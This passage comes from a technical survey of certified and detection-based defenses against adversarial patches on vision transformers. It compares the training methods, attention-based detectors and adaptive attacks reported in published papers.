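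Making certificates public may also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses a defense's certificates to guide its search, and reports that the attack reduced the median size of a successful change to the image by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For a patch defense, an attacker who can see the certificates could at least test which stickers remove them, or which ones add a certificate to an already wrong label.

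## Training classifiers to read partial images

The certificates in the earlier sections are valid regardless of the classifier's accuracy, so retraining the network can't invalidate them. But retraining can change how many images are certified, because certification depends on the labels the network gives to partial images.

A vote over columns can be correct even when many columns are mislabeled, so it benefits from a classifier that labels most columns correctly. Double masking certifies an image only if all 666 masked copies get the right label. If each copy independently had a 99.9% chance of the right label, all 666 would be right only 51% of the time. In practice, errors cluster under the few masks that hide the important part of the object, so training for double masking has to concentrate on those masks.

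### Fine-tuning on random columns

The simplest method is to train on the same kind of partial image that the defense will use. Salman and colleagues start with a network pretrained on full ImageNet images. They fine-tune it for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) to predict each image's label from one 19-pixel-wide column, whose position is chosen at random each time the image comes up. On one V100 GPU, training took about two days for WRN-101-2, their largest network, and a few hours for the smallest ones.

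Many of these training examples are nearly impossible to classify. If the dog is on the left and the column shows grass on the right, the label is still "dog", and a network can only get it right by guessing from the surroundings or memorizing the picture. This may be one reason the convolutional networks overfitted and needed early stopping.

The transformers are less sensitive than ResNet-50 to the width of the training columns. When voting over 37-pixel columns, a ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel columns certifies 19.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, while one trained on 37-pixel columns certifies about 27%. ViT-Small gains little from wider training columns. Training a transformer on narrow columns also takes less compute, because it can drop the hidden tokens during training too.

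### Reconstructing the image in three stages

In column fine-tuning, the network learns only from each image's label. Chen and colleagues also train ECViT, their transformer with isolated bands, to predict what the hidden parts of the image contain. The idea comes from language models that learn by filling in missing words. Because a narrow band gives little information about the far side of a picture, training starts with a wider visible band, which makes the task easier, and narrows it in three stages.

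| Stage | Visible band | Area to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 60% of the image | the whole image |
| 2 | 30% | 60%, centered on the band |
| 3 | the final column width (17% for 37 pixels) | 30%, centered on the band |

With 37-pixel columns, the network always has to reconstruct an area about twice as large as the one it receives, or slightly less.

The network doesn't predict pixels. A separate pretrained network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), converts each square of the full image into a code, and ECViT has to predict the codes. The training loss is

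L = CE(l, Y) + λ · CE(Z_R, H_R), with λ = 1,000.

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The first term compares the network's class scores l with the true label Y. The second compares its outputs H_R for the squares in the reconstruction area with their codes Z_R. In another version, the second term is the distance between the network's outputs and their targets, which are the output vectors of an ordinary pretrained ViT. That version certifies 40.8% of images at 37 pixels, compared with 41.7% for the first.

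After these stages, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the network with isolated band attention. To measure each stage's effect, they also trained versions that skip later stages, still for 120 epochs in total. The table gives percentages for ViT-Base on ImageNet with a 2% patch. The first row is their baseline, an ordinary ViT-Base fine-tuned on columns for the same number of epochs.

| Training | Clean, 37 pixels | Certified, 37 pixels | Clean, 19 pixels | Certified, 19 pixels |
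|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns only | 74.7 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 28.7 |
| Stage 1 | 78.0 | 38.8 | 72.6 | 38.0 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 78.4 | 40.7 | 73.3 | 39.7 |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 78.6 | 41.7 | 73.5 | 40.7 |

At 37 pixels, the first stage accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 points gained in certified accuracy, and the other two stages add 2.9. But the second row of the table both adds reconstruction and replaces ordinary attention with isolated bands. No row has isolated bands without reconstruction, so the two effects can't be separated. The change in attention probably matters little, since Salman and colleagues found that dropping hidden tokens hardly affected accuracy.

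### How much of ECViT's gain depends on the baseline

Chen and colleagues compare their 41.7% with PatchGuard's 26.0% and with their own baselines, but not with Salman and colleagues' transformers. The next table adds the transformers' results for 37-pixel columns.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Chen and colleagues' baseline | 74.7% | 31.9% |
| ViT-Base, Salman and colleagues | 73.2% | 38.2% |
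| ECViT-Base | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Small, Chen and colleagues' baseline | 69.0% | 28.1% |
| ViT-Small, Salman and colleagues | 67.1% | 30.7% |
| ECViT-Small | 69.9% | 29.7% |

For the Base network, progressive training adds about 10 points of certified accuracy over one baseline and 3.5 over the other. The 3.5-point gain seems the more realistic estimate, since a new training method should be compared with the best known result for the old one. It may still slightly overstate the benefit, because Salman and colleagues trained on 19-pixel columns and widened them only for the test. For the Small network, ECViT's certified accuracy is one point lower than that of ordinary column fine-tuning by Salman and colleagues, although its clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher.

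Chen and colleagues' baselines have higher clean accuracy than Salman and colleagues' networks but certify fewer images. The voting rule may be shrinking the winning class's lead without changing which class wins. Chen and colleagues let a column vote for every class that scores above 0.2, while Salman and colleagues give each column one vote. Under the threshold rule, a column that scores "dog" at 0.5 and "wolf" at 0.3 votes for both and adds nothing to dog's lead over wolf. ECViT uses the same threshold, so the rule may be lowering its certified accuracy too. The gap between the baselines and Salman and colleagues' networks could also come from differences in the quality of their starting weights.

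ECViT's advantage on CIFAR-10 also depends on the baseline. Against the larger of the two patch sizes, ECViT-Small certifies 65.1% of images, 13 points more than Chen and colleagues' ViT-Small but only 1.3 more than Salman and colleagues'. ECViT-Base certifies 76.4%, compared with 70.8% and 67.6% for the two ordinary ViT-Base networks.

### Pretraining with masked images

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct images before it receives any labels. During pretraining, most of each image's squares are hidden. The transformer processes only the visible tokens, and a second network, which is not needed after pretraining, uses its output to predict the missing pixels. The transformer is therefore trained from the start on short lists of tokens, the same kind of input it gets in a defense that drops tokens.

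In *ViP*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE-pretrained network on columns with the same settings as Salman and colleagues, so the comparison is cleaner than the one for ECViT. At column widths of 19, 25 and 37 pixels, MAE pretraining raised certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image by 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points. Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Doubling the fine-tuning to 60 epochs added another 1.1 points of certified accuracy at 19 pixels, bringing it to 41.4%. A larger MAE network added 5.8 points at a stride of 5.

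The 60-epoch MAE network certifies slightly more images at 19 pixels than ECViT does after 120 epochs (40.7%), though its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower. The two methods train reconstruction at different times and in different ways, but both score roughly two to four points higher than a well-trained ViT-Base.

Li and colleagues' detection results help separate the effect of MAE from the effect of a better ordinary training recipe. They tested three networks of the same size, none fine-tuned on partial images. DeiT is a ViT trained on labeled images with stronger data augmentation, meaning more varied random changes to the training images. The table gives clean accuracy and certified detection in percent.

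| Network | Clean | One 32-pixel patch | One 112-pixel patch | Two 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 81.8 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 12.5 |
| DeiT-Base | 81.9 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 26.4 |
| MAE-Base | 83.7 | 74.6 | 53.4 | 33.3 |

DeiT and the original ViT have nearly the same clean accuracy, but DeiT certifies more images, and its advantage grows from 4 points to 14 as the defense hides more of the image. MAE adds another 3 to 7 points, partly because its clean accuracy is higher. More than half of the improvement over the original ViT therefore comes from DeiT's training recipe, which involves no reconstruction. The difference in training may also explain the weak baselines in the ECViT comparison. Salman and colleagues started from DeiT weights, while Chen and colleagues describe their starting model only as an ImageNet-pretrained ViT.

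### Training on the most harmful masks

To prepare the classifier for double masking, *PatchCleanser* fine-tunes it with Random Cutout, which blacks out two 128-by-128-pixel squares at random positions in each training image. Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained this way still mislabeled some twice-masked images in which much of the object was visible. Random squares rarely land on the two positions that make a given image hardest to classify, so Saha and colleagues search for those positions during training.

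Checking every pair in the set of 36 masks would take 666 predictions for each training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds a nearly worst pair in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own and keep the one that gives the highest classification loss.
2. Add each of the other masks to that copy and keep the second mask that gives the highest loss.

This takes 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. A faster version starts each round with nine masks of 100 by 100 pixels, then tries only the four 69-pixel masks from the larger set that cover the worst of the nine. Two rounds take 2 × (9 + 4) = 26 predictions and produce two training images, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

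The next table compares the methods for ViT-Base on ImageNet. All results are for certification with 36 masks against a 3% patch.

| Training masks | Extra predictions per training image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random Cutout | 0 | 58.1% |
| Random pairs from the defense's 9 and 36 masks | 0 | 58.3% |
| Worst pair of 9 masks, full search | 45 | 60.5% |
| Worst pair of 9 masks, greedy search | 17 | 61.2% |
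| Greedy search, both sizes | 26 | 62.3% |
| Worst pair of 36 masks, greedy search | 71 | 63.8% |

Random pairs of the defense's own masks are no better than Random Cutout. The gain comes from choosing pairs that currently make the network misclassify the image, which doesn't require an exact search. Saha and colleagues also tried covering the area that most influenced the predicted label, using a standard visualization method called Grad-CAM to find it. For a ResNetV2-50, this certified 51.1% of images, compared with 50.9% for Random Cutout and 56.6% for Greedy Cutout. Their explanation is that a mask's long edges can also mislead the network, so the most harmful mask doesn't always cover the most informative area.

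Greedy Cutout lowers the ViT's clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0% but raises its certified accuracy by 0.4 points against 1% patches, 1.9 against 2% patches and 4.2 against 3% patches. The 100-pixel and 69-pixel training masks are the right sizes for a 3% patch, so smaller masks might help more against smaller patches. The ResNet gained 4.6 to 5.7 points at all three patch sizes, perhaps because it tolerated masks less well to begin with.

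Each training step with Greedy Cutout takes about ten times as much computation as with Random Cutout, because it involves 26 extra predictions and two training images. This assumes that adjusting the weights for one image takes about as much computation as three predictions. After training, classifying an image takes no more computation than before, and it can take less if fewer masks are used. With nine masks, the ViT trained with Greedy Cutout certifies 57.7% of images, almost as many as the one trained with Random Cutout certifies with 36. When the predictions for an image all agree, nine masks require a quarter as many predictions as 36.

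In 2025, Lyu and colleagues still fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, as *PatchCleanser* does, so some of the newer defenses may be able to certify more than their reported results show. Greedy search could help most with certificates that need more masks. For round-trip certification, MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, requires the classifier to predict the right label under up to four masks. Extending the greedy search to four rounds would take 36 + 35 + 34 + 33 = 138 predictions per image, while a full search would take 66,711.

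### When one small area decides the class

Greedy Cutout helped most on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in which a few strokes in the middle of the image determine the label. Certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4% of the image rose from 67.5% to 76.8% for the ViT and from 55.5% to 67.5% for the ResNet, and clean accuracy barely changed.

Traffic signs pose the same difficulty. Saxena and colleagues found that double masking certified very few of them with a normally trained ResNet-50, because central masks could hide the identifying symbol. They trained a second ResNet-50 with two of the defense's masks on every image. They placed one mask at a random position in the 6-by-6 grid. They placed the other in the central 4-by-4 part of the grid half the time and anywhere in the grid otherwise.

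| Network and training | Clean, defended | Certified | Defended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Small convolutional network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |

The study used 2,000 test images and one training run for each setting. Sampling error at that size is only about two percentage points, so the 55-point gain is certainly real, but its cause is less clear. The study compared networks trained with masks to normally trained networks that had never seen one, whereas *PatchCleanser* recommends training with Cutout. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary Cutout might have produced much of the same gain. The preference for central masks is also mild, raising the share of training images in which at least one of the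 four most harmful masks appears from 21% to 27%, and Saxena and colleagues didn't test the method without it.

Both networks in the study are convolutional. *PatchCensor* tested transformers on the same signs, but only for detection, which requires the correct label under one small window rather than two larger masks. The SVHN results show that a transformer can benefit from better mask training when the evidence is concentrated, but not whether a normally trained transformer would start as low as 4.8% on traffic signs.

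Training can teach a network to use whatever part of the symbol remains visible, such as the edge of a digit, but it can't help when the masks hide every difference between two classes. If a 30 sign and an 80 sign look identical outside a pair of masks, the classifier must give both masked images the same label, so the defense can't certify both signs. Saxena and colleagues don't report how many speed-limit signs their trained networks certify, and the 60% may come mostly from signs with a more distinctive shape or symbol.

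Smaller masks would leave more of the digits visible. In this study, the patch is 20 pixels wide and each mask is 38, so one mask hides 3.6 times the area of the patch. Using twelve masks per axis instead of six would reduce each mask's width to 29 pixels, but the defender would have to check 10,440 predictions per sign instead of 666. If the patch is large enough to cover the digit that matters, an attacker can paint a different digit there, and no mask or training method can recover the original.

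## Detecting patches from attention and token statistics

Unlike certified defenses, which don't have to find the patch, some defenses look for signs of one inside the transformer, then raise an alarm or neutralize the tokens that seem to contain it. They barely change how the network handles clean images, so they lose little clean accuracy. But none of them has a certificate, and the earliest patch defenses, which also tried to find the patch, failed against attackers who knew about them. How much we can trust these newer detectors therefore depends on how strong the attacks in the tests were.

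### Why a patch can leave a trace

In self-attention, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Token i gives token j the weight

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights for one query add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only by taking it from the others.

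The exponential makes large differences in weight possible. Suppose that 196 of 197 tokens have a score (the dot product divided by √d) of 0 for some query. The last token gets 0.5% of the weight if it also scores 0, 43% if it scores 5, and 99% if it scores 10.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how one key can receive most of the attention weight from nearly all queries at once. The queries and keys in a layer often form separate clusters, some distance apart. If a patch moves its key toward the queries, the key's dot products with all of them increase together. In simulations with random vectors, a smaller change was enough when the vectors were longer, when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger entries, and when the inputs' average was further from zero.

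Training seems to make transformers more vulnerable in this way. In the first layer of ViT-Base, the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 afterward. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an adversarial patch covering one 16×16-pixel square, optimized partly to attract attention, cut ViT-Base's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1%.

A defender can look for a patch by measuring attention, since a token that suddenly receives most of it is easy to notice. The patch may also cause detectable changes in the class token, which collects information from the patch, or in the patch's own tokens before any attention is applied.

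### Limiting or masking suspicious attention

A defender can change the attention formula so that no single token can dominate. Gu and colleagues found that attacked image squares draw a ViT's attention. They proposed Smoothed Attention, which divides the scores by a number called a temperature before taking the exponential. In the example above, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 10 into 5 and cuts that token's weight from 99% to 43%. It also reduces the weight of clean tokens that should receive high attention. Norman Mu and David Wagner presented another early defense of this type in a 2021 workshop paper, *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*.

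Limiting attention weights reduces the patch's influence but doesn't remove it. Even if each token's weight is capped at 5%, the nine tokens that a 32-pixel patch can touch could supply up to 45% of the information another token receives in every layer.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, look for the patch in the attention weights instead. They studied attention-based patches that cover 1 to 3% of the image and can reduce accuracy to 0%, and observed that these patches are active in only a few layers in the middle of the network. Their defense, ARMRO, searches those layers for tokens with unusually high attention and replaces the corresponding image squares with the input's average color. They report that it detects more than 95% of adversarial patches.

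### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) flags adversarial images but doesn't try to recover their correct labels. Its four-step detector uses a masked autoencoder (MAE) trained only on clean images.

1. Hide a random half of the image squares and let the MAE fill them in. Then hide the other half and fill it in too, so that the whole image is a reconstruction.
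2. Run the classifier on the original image and on the reconstruction.
3. From one chosen layer, take the class token and the attention that the class token pays to each image square. Measure how far each of the two differs between the original and the reconstruction.
4. Raise an alarm if either distance exceeds its threshold.

A clean image should change little when the MAE reconstructs it. If the image contains an adversarial patch, the reconstruction should weaken the patch, and the class token and its attention should move back toward their normal values.

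The attention in step 3 has to include indirect routes, because a patch can influence another token in one layer and reach the class token through it in the next. ViTGuard uses attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention matrix W_l with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

A_l = ½W_l + ½I, and Ã_l = A_l Ã_(l−1).

The identity matrix accounts for each layer adding its result to what was already in the token. The class token's row of Ã_l estimates how much each image square has contributed to that token.

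Sun and colleagues tested ViT-Base with 16-pixel and 32-pixel image squares on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), enlarging all images to 224 pixels. Their patch attacks change four of the 16-pixel squares or one of the 32-pixel squares, about 2% of the image either way. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that the detector caught when its thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of clean images. Patch-Fool is a patch attack, while PGD and SGM make small changes to the whole image. PGD uses the defended network's gradients, and SGM uses those of a different network.

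| Data and size of squares | Patch-Fool, 1% false alarms | Patch-Fool, 5% | PGD, 1% | SGM, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 98.5 | 99.5 | 89.5 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 pixels | 99.7 | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 32 pixels | 98.6 | 99.5 | 86.3 | 65.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 16 pixels | 93.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 43.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 32 pixels | 71.8 | 83.7 | 99.9 | 12.9 |

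Detection results on one type of attack are a poor guide to results on the other. On Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel squares, the detector catches almost every PGD attack but misses more than a quarter of the patches and most SGM attacks. Patch detection is also clearly worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the two CIFAR datasets. Sun and colleagues didn't test on full ImageNet, where most of the certified defenses have been evaluated.

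Attention is the most useful signal for detecting patches in these tests. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet with 16-pixel squares, the AUC against Patch-Fool is 0.994 for the attention distance and 0.780 for the class-token distance. With the same reconstructions, it is 0.668 for the difference in pixels and 0.828 for the difference in class probabilities.

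However, the best signal depends on the network. In CaiT, a transformer that adds the class token only in its last layers, the attention distance has an AUC of 0.687 and the class-token distance 0.901. On Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel square patches, an older detector that reconstructs images with a generative network outperforms both of ViTGuard's distances. Its AUC is 0.967, compared with 0.931 and 0.885 for ViTGuard.

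The low false alarm rate is ViTGuard's main practical advantage over certified detection. If one image in 1,000 contained a patch, ViTGuard with a threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce about ten false alarms per attack, compared with about 265 for PatchCensor on ImageNet. ViTGuard doesn't change the classifier, so apart from these alarms, clean accuracy stays at 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.0% on Tiny-ImageNet.

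ViTGuard is slow for a defense without a certificate. Sun and colleagues report 2.4 milliseconds for the MAE and 0.2 for the classifier. If the MAE figure covers one reconstruction, the full procedure takes 5.2 milliseconds, 26 times as long as an ordinary prediction. That is close to the 33-fold slowdown from a full column vote with dropped tokens. The MAE isn't much larger than the classifier, so a faster implementation is probably possible.

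ViTGuard also did better than ARMRO in a direct comparison. On the CIFAR datasets, under 1% of patched images got past ViTGuard, while 3.9 to 9.8% got past ARMRO. ViTGuard had the easier task, since it only had to detect the attack, while ARMRO had to restore the right label. But the test also favored ARMRO, because Sun and colleagues let it mask five image squares and limited the attack to four, although a 32-pixel patch can touch nine.

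### A detector trained on the class token

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The detector is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the transformer's output for the class token, using learned weights, and classifies the image from the result. Training requires attacked images, whereas ViTGuard needs them only to choose which layer to measure.

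Wu and colleagues tested three networks on ImageNet: ViT-Base with 16-pixel squares, ViT-Base with 32-pixel squares, and DeiT-Tiny. Five of their six attacks change the whole image slightly, and the sixth is Patch-Fool, set to attack one square.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under Patch-Fool | AUC, Patch-Fool | AUC, whole-image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 16 pixels | 79.3% | 24.6% | 0.994 | 0.979 to 1.000 |
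| ViT-Base, 32 pixels | 75.8% | 36.9% | 0.931 | 0.925 to 0.997 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.3% | 5.1% | 0.950 | 0.990 to 1.000 |

Wu and colleagues claim in their paper's summary that the AUC is above 0.95 for all six attacks, but two of their results for 32-pixel squares are lower, including the one for patches. Local Intrinsic Dimensionality, an older detector they ran for comparison, reached only 0.62 to 0.69 on patches.

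AUC alone doesn't show whether Protego would be usable, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including those with many false alarms. ViTGuard's attention distance also has an AUC of 0.931 against Patch-Fool on Tiny-ImageNet with 32-pixel squares, but at a 1% false alarm rate, even the combined detector catches only 71.8% of those attacks. Wu and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

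They don't report running times either, but a linear layer should add almost nothing to a transformer's running time. They acknowledge that the detector doesn't transfer well between networks. They also say that one training step, which subtracts the features of the clean image from those of its attacked version, won't be applicable in many cases. A deployed system has only the image it receives, so it couldn't subtract the clean features.

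### Transforming unusual tokens at random

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the right label without extra training or a second prediction. It examines the tokens before the first attention layer, when the patch has affected only the tokens it overlaps.

A token is a list of 768 numbers in ViT-Base. STRAP-ViT turns it into a probability distribution p by applying the same exponential formula that attention uses for its weights. It compares p with a reference distribution q, the average for the same position over a set of clean images. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

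JSD(p, q) = H(½p + ½q) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out and low when it is concentrated. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most log 2. Each token's suspicion score is the square root of its divergence.

The defense then changes the most suspicious tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe both a threshold calibrated on clean images and a fixed number K of tokens with the highest scores, and set K to 2, 4 or 8. For each selected token, STRAP-ViT draws at random from three transformations and applies the chosen ones in random order:

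- shrinking the vector if its length exceeds a limit
- scaling it down and shifting it
- replacing it with a probability distribution computed from it

There are 15 possible sequences. The altered tokens stay in the input, unlike in a defense that drops tokens.

The table gives the accuracy of ViT-Base on ImageNet under three patch attacks. Without an attack, the network has 80.5% accuracy, and STRAP-ViT lowers this to 80.1%.

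| Attack | Patch width | No defense | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 40 pixels | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Adversarial Patch | 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LAVAN | 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| LAVAN | 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

On these figures, STRAP-ViT almost cancels the effect of the attacks and adds very little computation. Computing the scores involves about 150,000 numbers per image, while ViT-Base performs billions of operations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no measured running times and don't test attacks that change the whole image.

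Several of the published results need checking before anyone relies on them. In every column, the accuracies for a different attack, RP2, with two, three and four patches per image are identical to those for GDPA with one patch of 40, 45 and 50 pixels. One accuracy for DINOv2, a second transformer, is 100.3%. The defense also appears to raise DINOv2's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 83.8% to 86.0%, which is unexpected because it destroys information in some of the tokens.

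The explanation of how many tokens to change is also inconsistent with the patch sizes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the changed tokens should cover at least half of the patch, but their illustration gives two tokens as enough. Two tokens cover 512 pixels, which is at most 32% of the 1,600 pixels in a 40×40-pixel patch. Covering half would take at least four tokens, or at least five for a 50×50-pixel patch. If changing two tokens does stop these patches, the patches must be fragile, perhaps because the attacker optimized each one as a whole without expecting any of it to change.

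Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compare STRAP-ViT's 78.8% with 62.1% for *PatchCleanser* and about 40% for the column votes. The two lower figures are certified accuracies, while the 78.8% is accuracy against one attack that ignored the defense. In its own tests, PatchCleanser had 69.9% accuracy under the stronger of two real attacks, though on a different network and with a smaller patch. STRAP-ViT may well do better against attacks of this kind, but the margin is uncertain.

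### Patches that were missing from training

A detector trained on known patches may learn what those patches look like instead of what makes patches harmful. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested this with ten published patches. They added each patch to 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from MS-COCO. They trained each detector on 60% of the clean images and 60% of the images with one patch, then tested it on the remaining images and on the other nine patches.

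The detectors are simple classifiers that use the features of an existing network, as Protego's does. The table compares features from a ViT with features from VGG16, a convolutional network, using the same type of linear classifier for both. Each figure is the percentage of images that the detector correctly identified as clean or patched, averaged over the ten choices of training patch.

| Features and data | Same patch as in training | Other nine patches | Other nine patches, with image noise |
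|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 97.9 | 69.3 | not listed |
| ViT, ImageNet | 96.5 | 76.9 | 71.3 |
| VGG16, COCO | 97.8 | 71.2 | not listed |
| ViT, COCO | 96.8 | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The best detector on familiar patches used VGG16 features with an AdaBoost classifier and reached 99.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can create a false sense of security. On new patches, AdaBoost was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy, and ViT features generalized better than VGG16 features.

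The drop is larger than it looks, because these accuracies include clean images and guessing would score about 50%. The dataset's split suggests that each test had equal numbers of clean and patched images. If so, the 96.5% accuracy on familiar patches with ViT features on ImageNet means that the detector got at least 93% of the clean images right. Its overall accuracy of 76.9% in the test with new patches then means that it recognized only 54 to 61% of those patches.

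The detector's accuracy also depends on which patch it learned from. With ViT features on ImageNet, average accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73 to 84%. Common training methods such as random changes to the images didn't clearly improve on the best result.

These patches are a limited test for transformers because they were optimized against three convolutional networks and lower the accuracy of ViT-Base only from 85.1% to 82.7%. The detectors therefore mostly had to recognize a foreign object, not an image that the transformer misclassified. A patch that does fool the ViT would change its internal features more, which might make it easier to detect.

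The study still raises doubts about Protego, whose detector also learns from attacked images. Wu and colleagues say it can defend against unseen attacks, but they don't report a test on an attack left out of the training data. Unseen attacks are less of a problem for ViTGuard and STRAP-ViT, which set their thresholds or references on clean images. A patch made specifically to look normal to the detector is a greater danger to them.

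### Attackers who know about the detector

The published tests against such attackers are few and weak. Wu and colleagues claim that Protego resists adaptive attacks but report no test of one. Such an attack looks fairly easy to construct in principle, because the detector is a single weighted sum that an attacker can include in the optimization.

Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on ViTGuard, but it made small changes to the whole image instead of using a patch. The attacker tried to change the predicted label while keeping the image's attention and class tokens close to those of its reconstruction. The attack fooled the undefended classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With the detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, these rates fell to 24.3% and 11.6%, and at 5% they fell to 6.7% and 5.6%.

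The Tiny-ImageNet result suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly optimized. The ordinary version, which ignores the detector, fools the classifier on nearly every image. With 16-pixel squares and a 1% false alarm rate, 13.3% of its successes escape detection. If both tests used the same network, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one. A competent adaptive attack should do at least as well, because the attacker can always use the ordinary version instead.

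Sun and colleagues also argue that the random masks make the attacker's optimization harder. The benefit is limited because an attacker can look for changes that work on average over many random masks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the same averaging as the standard way to make a patch work at different sizes, angles and positions.

STRAP-ViT is the only one of the three detectors tested against an adaptive patch attack. The attacker had to keep the patch's divergence below the highest divergence of any token in the clean image and make the patch work under all three transformations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that these patches lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. Ordinary attacks lowered it by only about 1 to 4 points, though they present the adaptive result as a success. They don't list the patch sizes, the number of images or the amount of optimization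 used in the adaptive test, so a better attack could lower accuracy further.

The limit on the patch's divergence also doesn't match how STRAP-ViT selects tokens. If the defense changes the two most suspicious tokens, a patch token just below the clean maximum could still rank second and be changed. The attacker should have tried to keep the patch's important tokens out of the top two. One token-sized square can be enough to fool an undefended ViT-Base, so a 40-pixel patch, which touches at least nine tokens, might still work after the defense changes a few of them.

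It is also unclear whether a patch has to attract unusual attention. A token affects the others through its attention weight and through its value, the vector that the weight multiplies. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in most cases the effect through the values contributed about 20 times as much to the gradient as the effect through the weights. An ordinary gradient attack therefore works mainly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

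With a 16-pixel patch, such an attack still reduced ViT-Base's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1%. Adding a term that rewards attention reduced it further, to 0.1%. On DeiT-Base, the attack without this term reduced accuracy to 16.8%. One version of the term lowered that to 13.1%, but another raised it to 19.3%, so pursuing attention doesn't always help the attacker.

These results make a patch with normal attention plausible but don't prove that one exists. The ordinary attack wasn't designed to attract attention or to avoid it, and Gu and colleagues observed that patches from such attacks do attract it. A proper test would keep the patch's attention within the range seen in clean images and measure how often the patch still changes the label, but none of the detector papers reports one.

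A detector that checks the class token in the last layer is harder to evade, because the classifier predicts the label from that token and a successful patch has to change it. But ViTGuard measures only the difference between the original image and its reconstruction. If enough of the patch's effect remains after reconstruction, both images will have the same wrong class token and the distance will be small.

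### Why removing suspicious tokens gives no certificate

A defense could drop the nine tokens that receive the most attention, which would remove a 32-pixel patch if every token it touches ranks in the top nine. To certify an image, however, the defender would have to prove that the remaining tokens give the correct label for every possible patch. The attacker controls pixels that influence the ranking, so the dropped tokens can differ from one patch to the next. With some patches, part of the patch may rank below the top nine and remain in the input. After the first attention layer, a patch can also change how much attention clean tokens receive, and the defense might then drop tokens that show the object instead.

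A covering mask set avoids this problem because the defender fixes the masks before seeing the image. In PatchCleanser, the attacker can influence which copies go through a second round, but not which masks are in the set, so one copy always hides the whole patch.

A defense can sometimes choose what to remove based on the image and still have a certificate. PatchGuard does this, but its proof relies on ranking blocks of features by the same evidence that decides the label. Attention and token statistics have no such fixed relation to the label, so a token with little attention or an ordinary divergence can still change the prediction.

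ViTGuard chooses its masks at random, so a mask may not hide the whole patch. A mask over a random half of the 196 squares hides all nine squares under a 32-pixel patch only about once in 600 tries. The MAE therefore nearly always receives part of the patch as input, and that part can affect how it fills in the masked squares.
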